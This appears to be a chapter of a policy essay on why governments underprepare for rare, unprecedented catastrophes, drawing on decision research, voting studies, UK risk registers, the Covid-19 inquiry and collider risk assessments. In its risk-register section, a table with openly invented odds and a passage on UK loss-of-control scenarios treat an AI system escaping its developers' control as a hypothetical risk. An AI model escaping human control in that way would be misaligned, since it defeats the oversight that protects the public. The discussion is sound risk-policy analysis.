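Much of the difference came from what the students happened to see. They typically pressed the buttons only 15 times before deciding, and across all six choices 78 percent of them saw the rare outcome less often than its true odds implied. In the insurance problem, all 12 students who saw the big loss less often than expected gambled, compared with 6 of the 13 who saw it at least as often as expected. Later results also influenced choices more than earlier ones. The second half of a student's samples predicted 75 percent of the final choices, and the first half only 59 percent.

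Craig Fox and Liat Hadar objected in 2006 that the students might not be undervaluing rare events, since many of them had seen hardly any. Barron and Ursino (2013), in *Underweighting Rare Events in Experience Based Decisions*, argue that some underweighting remains after allowing for this. Fox and Hadar's explanation would still apply to an official who has served only in quiet years. Such inexperience would be easier to correct than underweighting, because a briefing that states the odds ought to be enough.

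A briefing on a rare risk may lose its influence on officials as they watch years pass without a disaster. In experiments, people who read that a gamble carries a 1 in 20 chance of losing 20 tend at first to pay 1 to avoid it. After seeing the results of fewer than five rounds, they come to prefer the gamble. These experiments used small sums and counted events with a chance of up to 20 percent as rare, so they are only a rough guide to how people treat a 1 in 1,000 chance of catastrophe. For an emerging technology, there may also be no agreed odds to put in the briefing.

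### Elected politicians take the tests

In *Nonrepresentative Representatives*, Sheffer, Loewen and colleagues (2017) compared how citizens and sitting legislators in Belgium, Canada and Israel responded to several standard decision problems. The researchers explained in Good Authority, a political science website, that the legislators answered on tablets and laptops during hour-long interviews. In 2014, 154 legislators took a test about a deadly disease, and between 300 and 400 took most of the other tests in 2015. More than 1,500 citizens answered the disease question online, and about 4,400 answered the questions on loans and economic policy. The results below come from the study's *Supporting Materials for "Non-Representative Representatives"*.

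| Choice | Politicians | Citizens |
|---|---|---|
| Gambled when the question was about lives saved | 41% | 36% |
| Gambled when the question was about deaths | 80% | 71% |
| Put more money into a loan scheme that had lost money | 84% | 71% |
| Kept whichever economic plan they were told was current policy | 67% | 64% |
| Average sum for which they would wait two years, instead of taking $10 million in six months | $14.3 million | $14.6 million |

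In the usual version of the disease problem, some people choose between saving 200 of 600 patients for certain and a one in three chance of saving all 600. Others get the same choice described in terms of deaths, where either 400 patients die for certain or there is a one in three chance that nobody dies. The wording affected politicians about as much as it affected citizens, and most politicians preferred to gamble when they were thinking about losses. This could matter for precautions, because a precaution has a certain cost, while doing nothing is a gamble on avoiding a larger loss.

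The clearest gap was over sunk costs, the tendency to keep spending on something because one has already spent so much. Respondents read that a government had put $500 million into loans for small businesses and had got back less than it expected. Politicians were 13 percentage points more likely than citizens to approve another $100 million, which Sheffer and colleagues treat as a sunk-cost error. But the scenario also said that officials expected the extra money to recover the whole loss, so a politician who trusted them could reasonably have agreed. Politicians were also no more willing to continue after a loss of $200 million than after a loss of $50 million. If they had been trying to justify past spending, the bigger loss should have made them more willing.

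The researchers also conclude that politicians hold on to the status quo more than citizens do, but the three-point gap is within the margin of error. The two groups showed almost the same patience when asked about money for a community centre. About 30 percent of politicians contradicted themselves on that question, compared with half of the citizens, although having an interviewer in the room may have helped the politicians.

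Sheffer, Loewen and Lucas observed in *Long-term policymaking and politicians' beliefs about voters* that theorists mostly expect elections to make politicians short-sighted, but that there was surprisingly little direct evidence for this. They questioned more than 1,500 elected politicians over three years. If elections do make politicians short-sighted, reminding them of one should change their answers. A reminder raised the average sum for which politicians would wait from $14.0 million to $14.65 million, a difference small enough to be chance.

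### What voters reward

Healy and Malhotra compared federal spending on natural disasters with votes in more than 3,000 American counties at the five presidential elections from 1988 to 2004. They tracked changes within each county, so that lasting differences between counties would not distort the results, and allowed for national swings. From 1985 to 2004 the federal government spent an average of $3.05 billion a year on disaster relief and $195 million a year on preparing for disasters.

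Healy and Malhotra found that voters rewarded the president's party for disaster relief. When relief spending over the three years before an election rose from $1 to $10 per person, the party gained about 0.77 percentage points in the county, or one extra vote for roughly every $27,000. They detected no gain in votes from preparedness spending. The margin of error allows for a small reward, but not one as large as the reward for relief.

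The votes came only from payments to individuals, such as compensation to farmers for lost crops, and not from spending that helped a whole town, such as clearing debris. This is discouraging for anyone who wants precautions against a new technology, because safety tests and laboratory rules give everyone a little protection rather than paying individuals.

Healy and Malhotra then estimated how much damage preparedness spending prevents. A 1 percent rise in this spending over two election cycles, about $6.7 million, was associated with a 0.105 percent fall in damage over the next cycle, about $49 million, or about $7.37 saved per dollar spent. Including savings in later cycles, discounted and adjusted for wear and tear, they put the total at about $15 per dollar. These estimates are rough. The standard error implies a range of about $1.60 to $13 for the savings per dollar in a single cycle,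 though even the low end is above the break-even point. An additional dollar would probably save less than the average one, because governments tend to start with the best projects.

Healy and Malhotra called voters myopic, but they found no sign that voters cared more about spending in the year before an election than in earlier years. Voters also gave no credit for projects that started and finished within one presidential term. The prospect of successors getting the credit therefore doesn't fully explain why politicians neglect prevention.

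Gilens, Mendelberg and Short (2024), in *The Politics of Disaster Prevention*, dispute the idea that voters don't want prevention. Healy and Malhotra had studied presidential votes, which depend on many things, and had not asked voters what they wanted. Gilens and colleagues surveyed 2,932 American adults in 2021 and ran a second survey in 2023. When asked to choose, 69 percent preferred prevention and 20 percent preferred relief, according to Georgia Tech's *Americans Want Disaster Prevention, No Matter Their Political Party* (2026). A majority wanted more spending on prevention even if it meant higher taxes. Many respondents brought up prevention before the researchers had mentioned it, so they probably weren't just giving the answer that sounded responsible. Ballot measures to fund prevention were also as likely to pass as others.

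Surveys can overstate support for disaster spending. Gilens and colleagues cite an earlier study in which people learned what their state spent on preparedness and relief. On average, they wanted it to spend about six times as much on each, which suggests that people support spending more readily when answering a survey. The ballot measures are better evidence because voters knew they might have to pay.

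The two sets of findings are compatible if voters like prevention but don't notice it. Reporters cover flood rescues more than drain repairs. Politicians may also misjudge their voters. Legislators typically think the public cares more about disaster relief than preparedness, according to the 2035 Initiative's *Voters care about disaster preparedness just as much as relief*.

Voters may reward disaster prevention when they can see it. In the late 1990s a federal programme called Project Impact gave 57 communities grants of $500,000 or $1 million to prepare for disasters together with local businesses. Between 1996 and 2000 the Democrats, who held the presidency, did 1.9 percentage points better in participating counties than elsewhere. Healy and Malhotra warn that other differences between the counties could explain this. The Bush administration cancelled the programme in February 2001, on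 the day an earthquake struck the Seattle area, where people credited Project Impact with limiting the damage.

All these studies concern floods, storms and epidemics, which most voters have at least seen on television. *Agencies and Science-Experiment Risk* (Johnson, 2016) found that American agencies can be much more relaxed about an unprecedented danger, at least when their own experiments would cause it. Regulators often step in when a private company's activity has a one in a million chance of killing one person. But in 2000 a US government laboratory started a particle collider that critics feared might create "strange matter" and destroy the Earth. Under one safety model, the chance of making a dangerous particle was at most 1 in 10,000, which the physicists who reviewed the risk for the laboratory called "a comfortable margin of error".

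Johnson calculates that a 1 in 10,000 chance of killing everyone is equivalent to more than 700,000 certain deaths. This overstates the danger from the collider, because 1 in 10,000 was an upper limit on the risk rather than an estimate of it, and physicists had other reasons to think the true risk was far smaller. But no regulator would approve a food additive on the basis of such a limit. Johnson doubts that elected politicians will correct judgements of this kind, partly because the danger sounds like science fiction.

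### Why prevention looks like waste

Voters may have a sensible reason to be wary of prevention. In *Preventing Prevention* (2019), the political scientists Sean Gailmard and John Patty modelled voters who cannot tell whether a politician proposes a preventive project because it is necessary or because it serves a private interest.

Suppose, to illustrate this kind of distrust, that 80 of 100 mayors are honest and propose a flood barrier only if engineers privately tell them the town needs one, which happens to 8 of them. The other 20 always propose a barrier because contractors reward them for it. Of the 28 mayors who propose one, 20 are corrupt. A voter who can't judge the engineering has good reason to oppose all 28, and an honest mayor who expects this will keep quiet even when the town needs a barrier. After a flood, anyone can see that people need help, so relief spending arouses less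 suspicion.

If distrust is the problem, telling voters that prevention is a bargain won't do much good. They need someone they trust to confirm that the danger is real.

A precaution that works can also remove the evidence that anyone needed it. For decades programmers saved memory by storing years as two digits, which meant that many computers would treat 2000 as 1900. Engineers could demonstrate the fault by setting a computer's clock forward. The US Commerce Department estimated in 1999 that American government and business would spend about $100 billion dealing with it. When 1 January 2000 passed without widespread failures, many people decided that the problem had been a hoax.

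The Y2K bug was a real fault. It made a hospital computer in Sheffield miscalculate the ages of pregnant women, and more than 150 of them received wrong estimates of their risk of having a baby with Down's syndrome. But sceptics of the spending on repairs also had a good argument, because Italy, Russia and South Korea had reportedly done much less to prepare and still had few serious failures. The economist John Quiggin argued in 2005 that much of the spending was unnecessary, and that many organisations could have waited and repaired whatever broke. Defenders of the spending reply that latecomers could use repairs that others had paid for, and that some of these countries depended less on computers.

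It was probably right to check banks and power grids thoroughly for the Y2K bug, and wasteful to check everything else as carefully. The quiet New Year's Day in 2000 doesn't settle whether the repairs were needed, because both sides can explain it. Comparing similar organisations that did and did not make repairs would be a better test, but few people made that comparison after the danger had passed.

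Governments took the year 2000 problem seriously beforehand, even though nothing like it had happened before. They knew the exact date, programmers could show them the fault, and the repair was tedious but well understood. People who warn about an engineered virus or a future AI system can rarely give a minister anything so definite.

### When governments do plan ahead

Democracies do sometimes accept costs now for benefits decades later. In *Governing for the Long Term* (2011), the political scientist Alan Jacobs compared pension policy in Britain, Canada, Germany and the United States. He argued that governments invest for the long term if they feel safe enough about the next election, expect the investment to produce the later benefits, and have the institutional power to overcome opposition from the groups that would bear the cost.

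In 1995 Canada's chief actuary projected that the national pension fund would run out by 2015. The federal and provincial governments agreed to raise contributions from 5.6 percent of covered earnings in 1996 to 9.9 percent in 2003, long before any pensioner would have missed a payment.

The expected benefit of guarding against a new technology's risks is usually hard to estimate. An actuary can predict the number of pensioners in 20 years fairly well, because all of them have already been born. Nobody can predict with similar confidence how much harm a technology that does not yet exist will cause. Even a government that cares about the long term may therefore hesitate to spend money on preventing that harm. A body that represents future generations may give them more political influence, but it won't produce a forecast that everyone accepts.

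### How much discounting explains

Governments also reduce the weight of distant disasters deliberately. The social discount rate is the yearly percentage by which a government marks down future costs and benefits when it compares them with present ones. Economists often calculate it with the formula

r = δ + ηg

where r is the discount rate and δ (delta) is the rate at which the government marks down the future simply because it comes later or may never come. The growth rate g is the expected yearly rise in consumption per person, and η (eta) measures how quickly extra consumption loses value as people get richer. If people in 50 years are much richer, an extra pound will do less for them than it would for someone today.

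The *Green Book* is the UK Treasury's manual for appraising public spending. Its 2022 edition sets time preference (δ) at 1.5 percent, the elasticity of marginal utility (η) at 1 and annual growth in consumption per person (g) at 2 percent, which gives a discount rate (δ + ηg) of 3.5 percent a year. At a constant 3.5 percent, £1 billion of harm in 50 years counts as £1 billion ÷ 1.035⁵⁰, or about £179 million, today.

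The Treasury lowers the rate over time because growth is harder to predict further ahead. In the 2022 edition, the rate is 3.5 percent for the first 30 years and 3 percent from year 31 to year 75, with further cuts after that. The same harm then counts as £1 billion ÷ (1.035³⁰ × 1.03²⁰), or about £197 million. The rate for risks to health and life is lower, because the Treasury reasons that a life doesn't lose value as people get richer. It starts at 1.5 percent and drops to 1.29 percent after 30 years, so the £1 billion counts as about £495 million.

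Two thirds of δ, or 1 percentage point, is the Treasury's allowance for catastrophe, meaning events that would wipe out a policy's benefits or change them drastically. British officials have put a number on disasters without precedent, but they use it as a reason to spend less on the future. That is reasonable for a bridge, which is worth less if a war may destroy it, but it is a poor way to judge a measure that would make the catastrophe less likely, because the allowance stays the same whether or not the measure works.

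A large enough disaster would also make the assumption about growth wrong. If consumption per person fell by 2 percent a year instead of rising, the formula would give a discount rate of 1.5 − 2 = −0.5 percent. At that rate, £1 billion of harm in 50 years would count as about £1.28 billion today, because the people harmed would be poorer.

Discounting makes much less difference to risks a few years off. At 3.5 percent, £1 billion of harm in five years still counts as about £842 million. A pandemic could start next year, so discounting doesn't justify neglecting pandemic planning. It also doesn't explain the neglect of disaster preparedness in the United States. Even if the $7.37 that Healy and Malhotra estimated for each dollar spent took ten years to arrive, a government would have to discount the future at more than 22 percent a year for refusing the investment to make sense.

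Politicians may be that impatient in practice, whatever the Treasury recommends. Requiring $14.3 million in two years to give up $10 million in six months implies a discount rate of roughly 27 percent a year. Even at that rate, a harm three years away keeps about half its weight, so a disagreement over probability as wide as the one at NASA would affect a government's decision far more than its impatience would.

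## How official risk assessment leaves out the unprecedented

Governments often deal with disagreements over probability by asking officials to score each risk for likelihood and impact. The scores go into a risk register, a government's list of the emergencies it plans for. A danger that is missing from the register, or near the bottom of it, usually gets no plan and no money, even if nobody has ridiculed it.

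The UK's register is unusually easy to examine because the public inquiry into Covid-19 forced the government to hand over internal documents. *Module 1 report* (2024), by the inquiry's chair, Heather Hallett, explains how officials compiled the register and why the country had prepared for the wrong pandemic.

### From a department's list to a national plan

The UK government keeps a classified National Security Risk Assessment and published the public version, the *National Risk Register 2026*, on 14 July 2026. To compile the register, officials ask experts inside and outside government what could go wrong. According to the Cabinet Office's *Risk assessment methodology*, a department or other public body then takes responsibility for each risk and scores it.

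Assigning a risk to a department gives somebody the job of preparing for it, but some risks don't clearly belong to any one department. Before 2020 nobody had assessed what a lockdown would do to the economy. The Department of Health wrote the disease scenarios, the Cabinet Office ran the assessment process, and the Treasury helped to design the method for estimating economic effects. Between February and April 2020 the economy shrank by 25 percent, partly because of lockdown. In 2022 a new board of officials called the missing assessment "a significant gap".

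The department responsible for a risk writes a "reasonable worst-case scenario", the worst version of the event that officials consider plausible. Under guidance from 2019, which the UK Covid-19 Inquiry (2024) published, departments were to base each scenario on suitable evidence, such as intelligence reports, accurate datasets or historical precedent. This makes it harder for a department to exaggerate its own risks, but a technology that does not yet exist has no datasets or precedents. Frisch and Peierls's calculation about uranium might have qualified, since the guidance listed those kinds of evidence only as examples, but a department with no physicists would have struggled to judge it.

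Officials also leave out events they consider too unlikely. The UK government's *National risk register of civil emergencies chapter 3 methodology* describes an older edition of the register that covered emergencies "reasonably likely to happen" within five years. That phrase suggests a higher threshold than officials used. In 2014 and 2016 they excluded any risk with less than a 1 in 20,000 chance of happening in the next five years, however large the loss would be. They would therefore have left out an event with a 1 in 25,000 chance of killing all 69 million people in the UK within five years, which amounts to 2,760 deaths on average, even though the 2014 assessment included an outbreak of a new disease that would kill 200 people.

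Officials score the likelihood of each remaining risk from 1 to 5. They now consider the next two years for deliberate attacks and five for everything else, according to the UK government's *A Guide to the 2026 National Risk Register* (2026). If a technology will not be dangerous for ten years, the assessed likelihood of harm is zero, even if the precautions would take ten years to build. Until 2019 the National Security Risk Assessment looked 20 years ahead. Officials then merged it with a separate list of domestic emergencies and set a new cut-off based on the chance of an event in the next one to two years.

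Officials also score impact from 1 to 5 and plot the two scores on a grid. Any event with a chance below 0.2 percent gets the lowest likelihood score, and any catastrophe gets the highest impact score. In 2026 the loss of drinking water is in the same square as a pandemic that makes half the population ill. Human extinction could not score higher for impact than either. Departments and local emergency services plan for the scenarios in the register, so their plans tend to omit whatever the scenarios omit.

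### Two catastrophes on the same scale

The table illustrates the effect by comparing a familiar risk (a new pandemic) with a speculative one (an AI system that escapes its developers' control and cannot be stopped). The figures for AI are invented, because nobody knows the real ones.

| | New pandemic | AI system that nobody can stop |
|---|---|---|
| Evidence | Three pandemics in the 20th century | No precedent, and experts disagree |
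| Chance within five years | About 14% | Assume 1 in 600 |
| Likelihood score | 4 | 1 |
| Deaths in the UK | 820,000 | Assume 69 million |
| Impact score | 5 | 5 |
| Chance × deaths | About 116,000 | 115,000 |

The pandemic probability comes from officials, who told a new health secretary in 2018 that the chance of an influenza pandemic was 3 percent a year, based on the three in the last century. Over five years, the chance is 1 − 0.97⁵, or about 14 percent. The death toll is the worst case from the 2019 assessment, which overstates the danger because most pandemics are milder.

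Both risks cause about the same number of deaths on average, but the AI risk scores three points lower for likelihood. If its chance were 1 in 60,000 instead of 1 in 600, its scores would be the same, although it would justify only a hundredth of the spending on precautions. The likelihood score for an unprecedented danger depends mostly on whose opinion the department asks for. If the department listened to an expert who put the chance at 10 percent, the AI risk would move up beside the pandemic.

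Even the score for a pandemic is uncertain. The UK Health Security Agency (UKHSA) uses a method similar to the national register's and the same five-year window (UKHSA, *Health Security Risk Assessment (HSRA) 2025 edition*). In June 2026 the agency put the chance of a pandemic of influenza or a new coronavirus above 25 percent (Le Net, 2026, *Pandemic odds top 25% as UKHSA flags respiratory infections as biggest threat*). A month later the national register put the chance of a pandemic at 5 to 25 percent. The agency may have had a milder pandemic in mind, but the difference is large for a danger with a century of records.

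### How the UK prepared for the wrong pandemic

In 2019 the UK government had two worst-case scenarios for infectious disease in humans. In one, an influenza pandemic made half the population ill and killed 820,000 people. In the other, a new disease other than influenza made 2,000 people ill and killed 200. Officials had no scenario for a new disease that spread as widely as pandemic influenza. Covid-19 was such a disease, and it killed more than 200,000 people in the UK.

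The figure of 200 came from the outbreak of SARS, a coronavirus disease, in 2002 and 2003. In 2013 an expert committee advised the Department of Health that another outbreak on that scale was likely, but that it could not estimate the likelihood or impact of anything larger. The department nevertheless used SARS as its only model, in effect assuming that nothing larger would happen. Hallett called this a significant error.

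Officials also assumed that contact tracing would contain the small outbreak in one scenario, but they left measures to stop the spread out of the influenza scenario because they found the effect hard to predict. As a result, nobody planned to trace contacts or isolate people on a large scale. Mark Walport, then the government's chief scientific adviser, told the prime minister in 2013 that departments made too little use of the risk assessment for prevention, and he raised the point twice more in 2014.

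Some of the plans may not have existed. Between 2008 and 2019, the government repeatedly claimed in its risk assessments that the Department of Health had a national plan for SARS. The government could not produce this plan when the inquiry asked for it.

Several witnesses described Covid-19 as a black swan, a catastrophe too far outside experience for anyone to have foreseen. Hallett rejected this, because SARS and another coronavirus disease, MERS, had already caused serious outbreaks. In 2018 the World Health Organization had added "Disease X" to its list of research priorities, as a placeholder for an unknown infection that might cause the next pandemic. Hallett accepted that influenza was the greatest pandemic risk, as experts throughout the Western world had advised, and that it was rational to plan for it. She criticized officials for doing so to the exclusion of other possibilities.

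Hallett was judging with hindsight, which makes any danger look more obvious. But some governments acted on the same science beforehand. South Korea built up its laboratories and isolation wards after a MERS outbreak in 2015, and Taiwan prepared after SARS. Both found and isolated early cases of Covid-19 quickly. The UK had one confirmed case of SARS and no deaths. South Korea and Taiwan may have had better reason than the UK to expect more outbreaks, but the contrast also fits people's tendency to prepare for disasters they remember.

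### Two exercises in 2016

British officials practised for a coronavirus outbreak in February 2016, when Exercise Alice simulated the arrival of MERS, beginning with three patients and growing to 50 cases with about 650 possible contacts. The participants asked about South Korea, which had quarantined some 17,000 people the year before. They agreed on 12 actions, including a briefing paper on South Korea's response, a way to expand testing, and a comparison of quarantine with voluntary isolation. The Department of Health never assigned the actions to anyone. Its most senior official told the UK Covid-19 Inquiry that staff had partly completed some of them, but the paper on South Korea and the plan for quarantine were still unfinished when the pandemic arrived.

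That October more than 950 people took part in Exercise Cygnus, a three-day simulation of an influenza pandemic. The exercise began in the pandemic's seventh week, so nobody could practise stopping the disease early. The organisers concluded that Britain's preparedness was "currently not sufficient to cope with the extreme demands of a severe pandemic".

At a committee meeting in February 2017, ministers asked for work on more radical ways to slow a pandemic. The board of officials responsible for following up Cygnus left this out of its work plan, and the ministers' committee never met again. Matt Hancock, who became health secretary in 2018, told the inquiry that he had found the board's existence reassuring. The board did not meet between November 2018 and November 2019, while many officials were preparing for Britain to leave the European Union without a deal.

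This was indefinite postponement, and it is hard to defend with the cost-loss rule. A government can reasonably decide against keeping a large stock of unused hospital beds, because they are expensive. But a briefing paper on South Korea costs almost nothing, so even a small chance of a coronavirus pandemic would have justified writing one. The paper might not have changed much, since the government would still have had to pay for laboratories and contact tracers, but officials would at least have known what they were choosing not to fund.

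Secrecy made the exercises easier to forget. The Local Government Association, which represents councils, did not learn about Exercise Alice until autumn 2022. Hallett recommended that governments publish a report within three months of each exercise and, within six months, a plan setting out who will do what. In the UK Covid-19 Inquiry's *Chairs statement M1* (2024), she also called for a UK-wide pandemic exercise at least every three years.

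### Making imagination a routine

According to Hallett, nobody at the Department of Health or its public health agency considered the two exercises together and asked how Britain might stop a new disease that could cause a pandemic. *The 9/11 Commission Report* (2004) had described a similar failure in the United States and listed failures of imagination, policy, capabilities and management.

In 1999 the US Federal Aviation Administration's intelligence office considered whether Osama bin Laden's followers might carry out a suicide hijacking. It judged this unlikely because dead hijackers could not bargain for the release of prisoners. Analysts had reasoned about the threat rather than dismissed it, but they did not ask what they would expect to see if they were wrong.

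The 9/11 Commission recommended "routinizing, even bureaucratizing, the exercise of imagination", and described four steps that military analysts had developed after Pearl Harbor. Analysts imagine how an enemy could launch a surprise attack, identify the signs that would appear beforehand, collect intelligence on those signs, and set up defences against the most dangerous possibilities. The CIA's counterterrorism centre had not taken these steps for attacks with hijacked aircraft. If it had, one sign on its list might have been a suspected extremist learning to fly large jets. In August 2001 the authorities in Minnesota arrested such a man, Zacarias Moussaoui. FBI agents there suspected him of planning a hijacking, but officials at headquarters discounted the idea.

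The same steps could work for a new technology. An official who cannot estimate the chance of an engineered pandemic can still list the skills and equipment needed to cause one, and find out who is acquiring them. But a long list of signs produces many false alarms, and the Commission acknowledged that the important signs are much easier to recognise after an attack.

The Covid-19 inquiry concluded, on balance, that groupthink was a "systemic flaw" in Britain's preparations, according to Civil Service World's *Covid inquiry groupthink and churn fuelled UK government's poor pandemic response*. It used the term to mean the tendency of people in a group to think about the same things in the same way. The inquiry recommended that teams of scientists, economists and other experts from outside government challenge official assumptions by asking "what if" questions, according to Civil Service World's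 *Covid Inquiry calls for 'fundamental reform' to civil emergency planning*.

Groupthink is hard to distinguish from ordinary agreement among experts, and the experts were right that influenza was the biggest danger. Oliver Letwin, a minister responsible for resilience until 2016, gave the inquiry a more useful account of what went wrong. He said that it would have been absurd for him to overrule the scientists, but that he should have asked whether they had considered the right questions.

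### What the government has changed

A House of Lords committee on risk planning had called for reform before Hallett reported. Its report, *Preparing for Extreme Risks* (2021), argued that the government dealt poorly with unlikely but very damaging events. It criticised the secrecy of the process and the two-year window, and proposed an independent office for preparedness under a chief risk officer. The government has since lengthened the window to five years for risks other than deliberate attacks.

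The Cabinet Office's *The UK Government Resilience Action Plan* (2026) describes further changes. Pandemic planning now covers all five routes by which a disease can spread, instead of starting from influenza. Expert panels with independent chairs review the risks, and the government has held its largest ever pandemic exercise. But the basic method is the same. Departments still write a reasonable worst-case scenario for each risk, although Hallett recommended moving away from reliance on single scenarios. The government also kept a lead department for each risk. The UK Covid-19 Inquiry's *About this module* sets out the recommendation to abolish this arrangement for emergencies that affect the whole country. The Cabinet Office says lead departments have the most relevant expertise.

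Defence Online (2026) reports that the 2026 register contains seven new risks. At least two of them follow real events. Officials added a failure of widely used digital systems after a global computer outage in July 2024, and a cyber attack on water supplies after reports of such attacks. Learning from events is sensible, but it adds a risk only after someone has been harmed.

Engineered pathogens fit the register fairly well. They have no separate entry in the government's list of its most significant risks, but that list includes a pandemic caused by an unknown pathogen and attacks with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Hospitals need tests, protective equipment and vaccines whether a virus came from a bat or a laboratory, so much of the preparation is the same. Prevention depends more on the source. Screening orders for synthetic DNA, for example, might stop someone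 from building a dangerous virus but would not stop a bat virus from infecting people.

AI fits into the register less easily because the numbered entries are acute risks, which are sudden events such as floods. The government classes AI as a chronic risk, meaning a continuous problem that gradually weakens the economy, security or way of life. It assesses these risks separately in its Chronic Risks Analysis, first published in 2025. Departments must also consider how AI could make each acute risk worse. This works for dangers such as faster cyber attacks, but it works badly for an AI system escaping human control, which could itself be a sudden event.

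In February 2026 the MP Iqbal Mohamed asked whether the next register would include such loss-of-control scenarios. The security minister, Dan Jarvis, did not promise to add them, but said that the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology already had them on its own AI risk register (Parallel Parliament, *Artificial Intelligence*, 2026). The government has therefore not dismissed the danger. But Jarvis also spoke of maximising AI's potential for growth, which is part of the same department's job.

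### When the sponsor assesses the danger

A department that promotes a technology has a reason to find it safe. It also employs the people who understand the technology best, so excluding it could make the assessment worse. Physicists faced this problem when they assessed the Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider at Brookhaven National Laboratory in New York, which critics feared might destroy the Earth.

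The disaster would start with a "strangelet", a hypothetical lump of strange matter that could turn ordinary matter into more of itself. The laboratory asked four physicists to review the danger. One of them, Wit Busza, led an experiment planned for the collider. The European laboratory CERN was planning similar collisions, and a group there published its own assessment.

Cosmic rays have struck the Moon for 4.5 billion years, and if such collisions easily made dangerous strangelets, the Moon would be gone. Busza's group used the Moon's survival to calculate upper limits on the risk. The CERN group used the number of exploding stars astronomers observe to estimate that the chance of a rapid catastrophe during the collider's planned ten years was less than 1 in 50 million.

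In *A critical look at risk assessments for global catastrophes*, the physicist Kent (2003) found basic mistakes in how both groups described these limits. The CERN group had written that the collider would be safe to run for 500 million years. But a risk just under its limit of 1 in 50 million every ten years would mean about a 63 percent chance of destroying the Earth over that time. Even over ten years, a 1 in 50 million chance of killing six billion people amounts to 120 deaths on average. Kent argued that consistency with existing radiation policy would require a chance no higher than about 1 in a million billion per year.

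After Kent's criticism, Busza's group removed its claim of "a comfortable margin of error" and said that it would not decide how much risk was acceptable. It also refined its calculations, which lowered its limits tenfold. Kent understood that the government had authorised the experiments partly on the basis of the original version. He did not know of Brookhaven seeking approval again.

The collider was still probably safe. A catastrophe would have required several unlikely things to be true, including that stable strange matter exists and that the collider could produce a negatively charged lump of it. Physicists generally found the theoretical arguments against these conditions convincing, and Busza's group considered them sufficient without any calculation based on the Moon's survival. Kent objected to letting scientists chosen by the laboratory decide what risk the public should accept,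 but he did not challenge the group's conclusion.

A safety argument can also contain a mistake that nobody has noticed. In *Probing the Improbable* (2010), Toby Ord, Rafaela Hillerbrand and Anders Sandberg pointed out that the total risk has two parts:

P(disaster) = P(disaster if the argument is sound) × P(sound) + P(disaster if it is flawed) × P(flawed)

Suppose an assessment puts a risk at 1 in a billion but has a 1 in 1,000 chance of containing a serious flaw, in which case the true risk is 1 in 10,000. The possibility of a flaw then contributes a risk of 1 in 10 million, a hundred times the official figure. Independent reviewers are valuable mainly because they can reduce the chance of an undetected flaw.

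Kent proposed agreeing on acceptable risk limits well before an experiment and including experts with no stake in it. Johnson wants American courts to review such decisions, because US law lets government agencies judge the danger of their own research. People can sometimes sue an agency for compensation after an accident, but not if the accident destroys the planet. Judges have less at stake than physicists, though they would still need physicists to explain the danger.

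### What a register can reasonably leave out

Katharine Hammond, who ran the Cabinet Office unit responsible for the risk assessments from 2016 to 2020, defended its approach at the Covid-19 inquiry. She said nobody could reasonably plan for everything. The system was supposed to identify useful capabilities, such as medical supplies and trained staff, and adapt them quickly to whatever happened. Writing several scenarios for each pandemic would have taken more staff than her unit had.

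Hammond was right that a register has to leave things out. The current one already has 95 entries, including linked scenarios. If officials added every catastrophe anyone could imagine, hundreds would share the top impact score, and a minister could no longer use the register to decide where to spend money. Planning for consequences that many emergencies have in common is also a good way to prepare for surprises.

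But Britain lacked the capabilities this approach depends on. In January 2020 its testing and contact tracing could handle only small numbers of cases, so officials had little to adapt. A system that could expand quickly would have helped against many diseases, without anyone having to predict which one would come.

The Royal Academy of Engineering, which reviewed the method for the government in 2021, recommended against using likelihood as the main way to set priorities, and Hallett agreed. Their advice makes sense where nobody can estimate likelihood well, but a government that ignored probability would have no grounds for rejecting a scenario, however improbable, if it was frightening enough. Officials could instead record a range of likelihood estimates and the reasons experts disagree.

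The scores for likelihood and impact also leave out half of the cost-loss rule, namely what a precaution would cost and how much of the harm it would prevent. A minister therefore cannot tell from the grid when an expensive precaution against a likely flood is worth less than a cheap one against an unlikely pandemic. If officials listed the cheapest useful precaution beside each risk, they could often decide whether to take it without agreeing on a precise probability.

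## What science fiction does to a risk in government

A president can learn from a film about a danger that officials left off the risk register. A resemblance to science fiction makes a danger easy to laugh at, so people who warn about new technologies often regard it as bad luck. But a film also gives officials a scene to picture, which a likelihood score can't do. According to two well-known stories, American presidents acted on neglected risks after encountering them in fiction.

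### What a resemblance is worth

Screenwriters choose disasters that are exciting, so a danger's appearance in a film is little evidence of whether it is real. Suppose that 10 of every 100 warnings about new technologies are right, and that 60 percent of the right ones and 60 percent of the wrong ones resemble a film. A warning that resembles a film then still has a 10 percent chance of being right. Resemblance counts against a warning only if wrong warnings are more likely than right ones to resemble a film, as they might be if films inspire some of them. But even if 90 percent of the wrong warnings resembled a film, the chance would only drop to about 7 percent (6 in 87). Under the cost-loss rule, that would justify spending about 30 percent less on a precaution, but not ignoring the danger.

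People treat being able to picture a danger as evidence that it's likely, but it isn't evidence either. In 1985 the psychologist Steven Sherman and his colleagues asked students to imagine catching an invented disease. Students who read about symptoms that were easy to picture, such as headaches, thought they were more likely to catch it, while those who read about symptoms that were hard to picture, such as an inflamed liver, thought they were less likely to. A film could therefore make officials take a new danger more seriously without giving them any new information about it.

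The label "science fiction" doesn't necessarily stop a government from spending money. In March 1983 Ronald Reagan proposed developing weapons that could shoot down Soviet missiles, and the next day Senator Edward Kennedy attacked the idea as "Star Wars". The name stuck, and many experts thought the plan was absurd, but Congress voted billions of dollars for it. But the plan was a weapons programme rather than a warning, and it had the president's support.

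### *WarGames* and the directive of 1984

The film *WarGames* opened on 3 June 1983. Its teenage hero programs his computer to dial telephone numbers until another computer answers, accidentally connects to one at the North American air defence command, and nearly starts a nuclear war. Reagan watched it at Camp David the next evening.

Kaplan (2016), in *‘WarGames’ and Cybersecurity’s Debt to a Hollywood Hack*, describes how Reagan put down his notes at a meeting about nuclear arms the following Wednesday and told his advisers and 16 members of Congress the plot of *WarGames*. Some of the lawmakers suppressed smiles. Reagan then asked General John Vessey, the country's top military officer, whether anyone could really break into the government's most sensitive computers. A week later, Vessey told him that "the problem is much worse than you think". Fifteen months after that, Reagan signed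 a directive on computer security.

Kaplan relied on interviews with participants and on documents from the Reagan Library, so the smiles and exact words he reports may come partly from memory. The White House directive is public. *National Policy on Telecommunications and Automated Information Systems Security* (1984) warned that foreign nations were already exploiting electronic systems and that terrorists and criminals could do so too. It did not mention the film. It also continued programmes begun under an earlier presidential directive, PD-24, and folded that directive's committees into new ones. It therefore extended an existing policy, although Kaplan considers it the first White House directive to discuss what people now call cyber warfare.

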